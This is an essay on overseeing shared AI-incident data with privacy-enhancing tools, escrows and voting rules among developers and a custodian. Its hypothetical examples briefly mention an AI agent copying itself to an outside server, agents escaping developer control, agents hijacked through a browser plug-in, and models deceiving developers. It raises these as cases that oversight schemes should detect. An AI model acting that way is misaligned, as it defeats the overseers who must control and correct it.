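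A consumer group's key protects people only if the group can judge what it is approving. Ausloos and de Souza (2025), in *The Many Faces of Data Access*, warn that a large number of new data access rules can overwhelm groups with few resources and strengthen those with enough to manage them. A group with two employees and a new program to review every week would probably sign whatever it received. The scheme should therefore pay for expert reviewers, from a budget that neither the developers nor the custodian can cut.

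Votes also offer little protection if whoever holds the decryption key can ignore them. Google's key service, which Cheu and colleagues describe, prevents this because each upload carries its own access policy. If developer E uploaded its June reports under a policy that allowed only counting, the custodian could not search them for names in July. The custodian could propose new rules only for later uploads, which E could refuse to send.

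Because Google has to publish every policy in a public log, it cannot show one phone a strict policy and another a lax one. Outsiders can check the log without Google's cooperation. But somebody has to read the log, rebuild the software and understand it, and a bad policy could apply to a month of reports before anyone does. Google also writes the phone software that checks the log, so phone owners have to trust Google not to remove the check in an update. AI developers could avoid this dependence by each writing their own checking software.

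The power to install updates is the hardest to share. A custodian that could install an urgent security fix alone could also install a program that copies the reports. If every fix needed five signatures, attackers could exploit a known flaw while the reviewers read the code. Google's policies can list several approved versions of a program in advance, but this doesn't help if all of them have the same flaw. The safest rule is probably to let any party suspend the system when someone finds a serious flaw, but to require the full vote to restart it with new software.

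Reviewers can also miss something and approve a bad program. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation cannot rule out flaws or backdoors in the software it identifies. Some companies publish their firmware's source code or pay for outside audits, but the returns are unclear, which may discourage others. A custodian could encourage both practices by buying only from suppliers that follow them.

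The choice of ε needs the same safeguards, since whoever sets it decides how much accuracy the public loses. Census Bureau officials made that decision for the 2020 census. Google's access policies include ε, so nobody can quietly weaken the protection of data that users have already uploaded.

Cryptography can't stop a host from switching off its machine, and outsiders could not tell whether a shutdown was a technical fault or an attempt to avoid an unwelcome answer. Cheu and colleagues keep copies of the keys in several enclaves, mainly so that the service survives breakdowns. If different organisations hosted those enclaves, no single host could end a computation, and the scheme could require any host that withdrew to publish its reasons.

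### The developer's veto and a duty to answer

A developer that can refuse any question can hide unfavorable results, and in a voluntary scheme it can always leave. Beers and Toner cite the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act as an example of a law that could overrule such refusals. This US bill would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

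The European Union already has a law of this kind. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, a national regulator vets researchers who want data from the largest online platforms. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides. A law on AI safety data could divide power the same way. Developer E could object that a query would expose a customer and suggest a broader category, but embarrassment would not be grounds for refusing.

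A duty to answer shifts power to whoever decides which questions are legitimate. A regulator that could compel answers about stolen credentials could also try to compel a search for users who criticise the government. A law should therefore list the permitted purposes, and developers and users' representatives should be able to challenge a question in court before the program runs.

Any law also weakens the fifth premise, because a legislature can change the rules without the consent of anyone in the scheme. That is appropriate in a democracy, but a developer that operates in several countries may not trust all of their legislatures with this power.

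### What the custodian still decides

Even if all five premises held, the custodian would still choose which questions to propose, explain what the answers mean and decide what to publish. Ausloos and de Souza observe that people with access to data become its interpreters and potentially its gatekeepers. A custodian that sees only totals can have the same influence if nobody else sees the totals.

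Suppose the five developers had 24 incidents in June, when their agents ran 8 million sessions, and 30 in July, when they ran 15 million. The custodian could correctly report either that incidents rose by 25% or that the rate fell by a third, from three per million sessions to two. If it wanted more regulation or more money from developers, it could emphasize the figure that helped its case.

The custodian could also ask many questions and publish only the most striking answer. Suppose it looks for sudden rises in 20 types of incident, and each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20). Readers who see only the false alarm will take it seriously, and nobody can check it against the raw reports.

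Some of this misconduct is easy to detect under the right rules. The custodian could publish every question before running it, and the system could release each answer to the developers, the custodian and the public at the same time. Critics could then point out that the rate had fallen, or that 19 other tests had found nothing.

A question that nobody asks is harder to notice. Ausloos and de Souza cite the artist Mimi Ọnụọha's work on "missing datasets", which shows that those with the resources to collect certain data often have no incentive to do so. For example, police forces collect a great deal of data, but little of it is about police brutality. A custodian that depended on developers for funding might never ask how often models deceive their developers. Letting outsiders propose questions would help, as long as the custodian had to publish the ones it rejected and its reasons.

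A custodian can also fail without doing anything wrong. Suppose 23 of the 24 incidents were trivial, and in the other an agent copied itself to a server outside the company. The total would be the same if all 24 were trivial. A count of severe incidents would show that there was one, but not what happened or whether it could happen elsewhere. To find that out, someone would have to read the logs and talk to the engineers, which a custodian limited to agreed computations cannot do. An inspector with access to the raw records could investigate, but people would then have to trust the inspector.

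The conclusion is therefore too broad. If the five premises held, developers would not have to trust the custodian to keep their data secret, but the public would still have to trust the custodian's judgement and rely on the inspectors for anything the totals could not show.

### Reports that open only when they match

A custodian can investigate without reading everything if each report stays sealed until something triggers its release. The law professor Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described such "information escrows" in 2012. They had in mind people who would make an accusation only if someone else had made the same one.

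Callisto, an American non-profit, built an allegation escrow for survivors of sexual assault. A survivor records what happened and who did it, and the system releases the record only if another survivor names the same person. A 2018 paper by Anjana Rajan, Lucy Qin and colleagues describes a version in which Callisto cannot read the records before there is a match. Developers could use a similar design if, for example, attackers hijacked agents at both C and E through the same browser plug-in and neither company wanted to be the first to admit it.

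1. Each company's software turns the plug-in's name into a random-looking code, with the help of a key server that does not learn the name. The same name always gives the same code.
2. The code determines a label and a straight line. C and E get the same label and the same line, which starts at 30 and rises by 12 at each step. The 30 is the key that unlocks the reports.
3. Each company encrypts its report and sends it to the custodian with the label and one point on the line. C sends the height after 2 steps, which is 54, and E sends the height after 5 steps, which is 90.
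4. The custodian sees two matching labels and passes both entries to an investigator.
5. The investigator works out that the line rises by 36 in 3 steps, or 12 per step, and traces it back to 30. Both reports open.

C's report alone gives the custodian one point, and lines from any starting height can pass through it, so the custodian can't work out the starting height. The key server is necessary because there are few enough plug-ins that a custodian able to calculate the codes itself could try every name until one gave C's label. The custodian could still do this by colluding with the key server, so a different organisation has to run that server and limit how many names anyone can submit.

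The design addresses the fear of being the first to report, which is one of the main reasons developers hold back. It also gives the custodian no choice about which reports to open. But like private set intersection, it needs an exact match, so it would miss AI incidents that people describe in their own words. A developer could also file an invented report to find out whether a rival had filed a real one. Matched reports should therefore go to an investigator and never directly to the other developer.

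The biggest drawback is that many failures happen to only one developer. Suppose each of the five developers has an independent 20% chance of having a particular type of failure. The chance that exactly one has it is 41%, and the chance that two or more do is 26%. About 61% of the failures that hit anyone would therefore stay sealed, however serious they were. A survivor of sexual assault can still go to the police alone if the perpetrator has no other known victims, but a developer with an embarrassing failure has much less reason to come forward. An escrow for AI incidents should open some reports immediately, such as those that involve a death or an agent escaping its developer's control, and keep the matching rule for less serious ones.

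Someone also has to control what counts as a trigger. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would compare photos people uploaded to iCloud with a list of known child abuse images. Apple would have been able to decrypt the matching photos only once an account had about 30 of them. To stop any one government from adding other pictures, Apple promised to use an entry only if child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied it. The cryptography was sound enough, but it could not guarantee that the list would stay the same, and security researchers objected that governments could force Apple to change the list or the rule. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

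### Who could learn what

The table compares five designs against four threats: a bribed employee of the custodian, a hacker who breaks into the custodian's systems over the internet, a court order against the custodian, and a supplier that secretly helps someone get the data. In the multiparty design, the custodian and two other organisations run the servers. In the enclave design, another company houses the machine. Each entry gives what someone could learn and who would probably notice.

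| Design | Bribed employee | Hacker | Court order | Colluding supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-data store | All 24 reports. The custodian might notice if it checks its access logs. | All 24 reports. Perhaps nobody until they appear online. | All 24 reports. The custodian would know, but the court might forbid it to tell developers. | All 24 reports, if the supplier hosts the data. Probably nobody. |
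| Remote query | Each developer's past answers. Developers might notice if the employee sent a query designed to leak more. | Each developer's past answers. Perhaps nobody. | Each developer's past answers. The custodian would know. | Raw reports, if the query software has a backdoor. A developer that monitors its network might notice. |
| Multiparty computation | Random-looking shares and the total. | The same, unless the hacker also breaks into the other two servers. | The same, unless courts reach all three organisations before they delete the shares. | Every developer's count, if one supplier hosts all three servers. Probably nobody. |
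| Enclave | Only the approved results. | Only the approved results, unless the software has a flaw. Perhaps nobody would notice an attack. | No past reports, if the enclave has erased them. | All the reports, if the chip maker forges attestations or the host tampers with the machine. Probably nobody. |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only the claims that E proved or refused to prove. | The same. | The same, although a court could order E to produce its log. | Possibly E's log, if flawed proof software leaks it. Someone who examined the software might notice. |

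All four alternatives to a raw-data store protect well against bribed employees and hackers. They protect less against dishonest suppliers, whom people are also less likely to watch for than thieves. Three organisations that run separate servers gain little from the separation if they all rent from the same cloud company. The custodian should therefore use different hosts and, where it can, different software.

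The table covers only secrecy. A bribed employee at one of the three servers could learn nothing from it and still falsify the total, unless the protocol used secret tags to detect tampering. A zero-knowledge proof is the best protection against falsified results because outsiders can check it themselves.

How much a court order can reveal depends on who holds the decryption keys. An opinion piece in CyberScoop, with links to the data-security company Virtru, discusses BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. Federal investigators have acknowledged that they cannot break BitLocker, but they can unlock a device if they have its recovery key. Microsoft commonly recommends that users back up this key to a Microsoft account, so the company may be able to unlock a customer's device. A custodian that kept a spare decryption key in case of accidents would expose developers to the same risk. It would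 do better to split any spare key into shares held by organisations in different countries.

### The dispute over power

Proponents of these tools see them as an answer to the old oversight question, "who watches the watchers?" Trask and colleagues argue that encrypted computation solves this recursive oversight problem because even a small organisation could audit data that it cannot see. Several organisations could also share control in a way that physical locks and contracts do not allow. In the 2026 double-blind pilot, they were more careful and described an enclave as close to a "trustless system" but not one.

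The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, wants governments to be able to monitor AI chips. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* counts the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance as one of the worst possible failures. It suggests the choice between verification and privacy is "perhaps a false dichotomy", since enclaves can protect private work while showing which code is running.

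Michael Veale, a law scholar at University College London, argues in *Some commonly held but shaky assumptions about data, privacy and power* (2025) that people misunderstand the role of data in making companies powerful. According to the summary in Veale's *Publications*, a company can sometimes do without other people's data if it has the "ability to orchestrate a protocol". Such a company decides what millions of devices compute together and gets the result without seeing what any of them contributed. Veale adds that this works only if the company can also make people follow the protocol.

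Veale has criticised such systems and also helped build one. Lynskey and Veale state in *Supplementary Written Evidence*, submitted to the UK Parliament in 2020, that Veale co-wrote DP-3T, the protocol on which Apple and Google based their Covid-19 contact-tracing system. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, and each phone checked for itself whether it had been near an infected person's phone. No central database recorded who had met whom.

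The UK first tried a contact-tracing app with a central database, then switched to the Apple-Google design in June 2020. Chatham House, a British think tank, uses the app's history as a case study of the balance of power between big technology companies and elected governments. In April 2021 the National Health Service wanted to update the app to ask people who tested positive to share a list of the places they had visited, but Apple and Google rejected the update because it broke their privacy terms. *How privacy activists sold our sovereignty* (2021), a hostile opinion piece in spiked, blames privacy campaigners for giving two companies this power over a government.

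The case supports both sides. The government could not change the rules alone, so the fifth premise held. People who had installed the app on the promise that it would not track their location got what they were promised. But two companies that no British voter had chosen made the decision, and they could have changed the rules themselves. A custodian's voting rule should avoid this outcome by giving the public's representatives a share of the control from the start.

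Barbereau and van Gend (2025) make the argument more general in *‘Must Fix Trust’*. They argue that large companies present privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) as a cure for distrust, then use them to make other organisations dependent on their infrastructure, a pattern they call the "PET Paradox". One of their examples is Amazon, which turned customers' smart-home devices into a network for other companies' products and set the terms for joining. The paper is a short position statement that rests mostly on other scholars' work. Its examples come from companies that already control many devices, so it gives less reason to worry about a small non-profit that controls none.

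Some critics object to what people do with the results. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023), in *When PETs misbehave*, warn that privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) may treat privacy as mere confidentiality, and that companies can then use them to promote intrusive practices. *You Still See Me* (2024) argues that a developer can build an AI system without seeing anyone's data and then use it to watch people. The researcher Elizabeth Renieris, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why PETs (privacy-enhancing technologies) may not always be our friends* (2021), fears that relying on PETs too much could make privacy "the handmaiden of surveillance". A custodian could cause this kind of harm if it developed a way to count dangerous requests in encrypted usage logs, because a government might then order developers to use the same method to identify the people who made the requests.

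Supporters do not really dispute this point. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" and give the example of someone who uses perfectly encrypted data to learn how to manipulate users. The two sides disagree mainly about which danger matters more. Supporters worry most about an overseer that knows too much, while critics worry most about whoever decides what everyone else's machines compute.

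For AI safety data, the critics' concern applies more to the developers and their suppliers than to the custodian. A custodian in a voluntary scheme cannot make anyone follow its protocol, so it lacks half of the power Veale describes. In the 2026 pilot, by contrast, Google owned the model, housed the machine and verified the attestation. A legal duty to answer the custodian's questions would shift some of the concern to the custodian, because it could then make developers take part. That duty may well be worth having, but it would make shared control over the questions much more important.

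Veale also notes that technology companies are increasingly encrypting their own operations, partly for privacy and partly, he suggests, to avoid liability for what they would otherwise see. This makes it hard for outside researchers to study systems on which even the companies lack data, and the problem is likely to grow. If developer E ran all its customers' agents in enclaves that kept no logs, it could truthfully tell the custodian that it knew of no incidents. A custodian would need a rule requiring such systems to record safety events in a form that approved programs can count.

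Barbereau and van Gend end with alternatives, including publicly owned infrastructure and open protocols that anyone can implement, as with email. An open protocol would suit a custodian. If the custodian published its software, question formats and definitions of an incident, another organisation could take over its work without the developers having to rebuild anything. Developers and the public could then replace a custodian that asked timid questions or slanted its reports, even if they could never prove it had done so on purpose.
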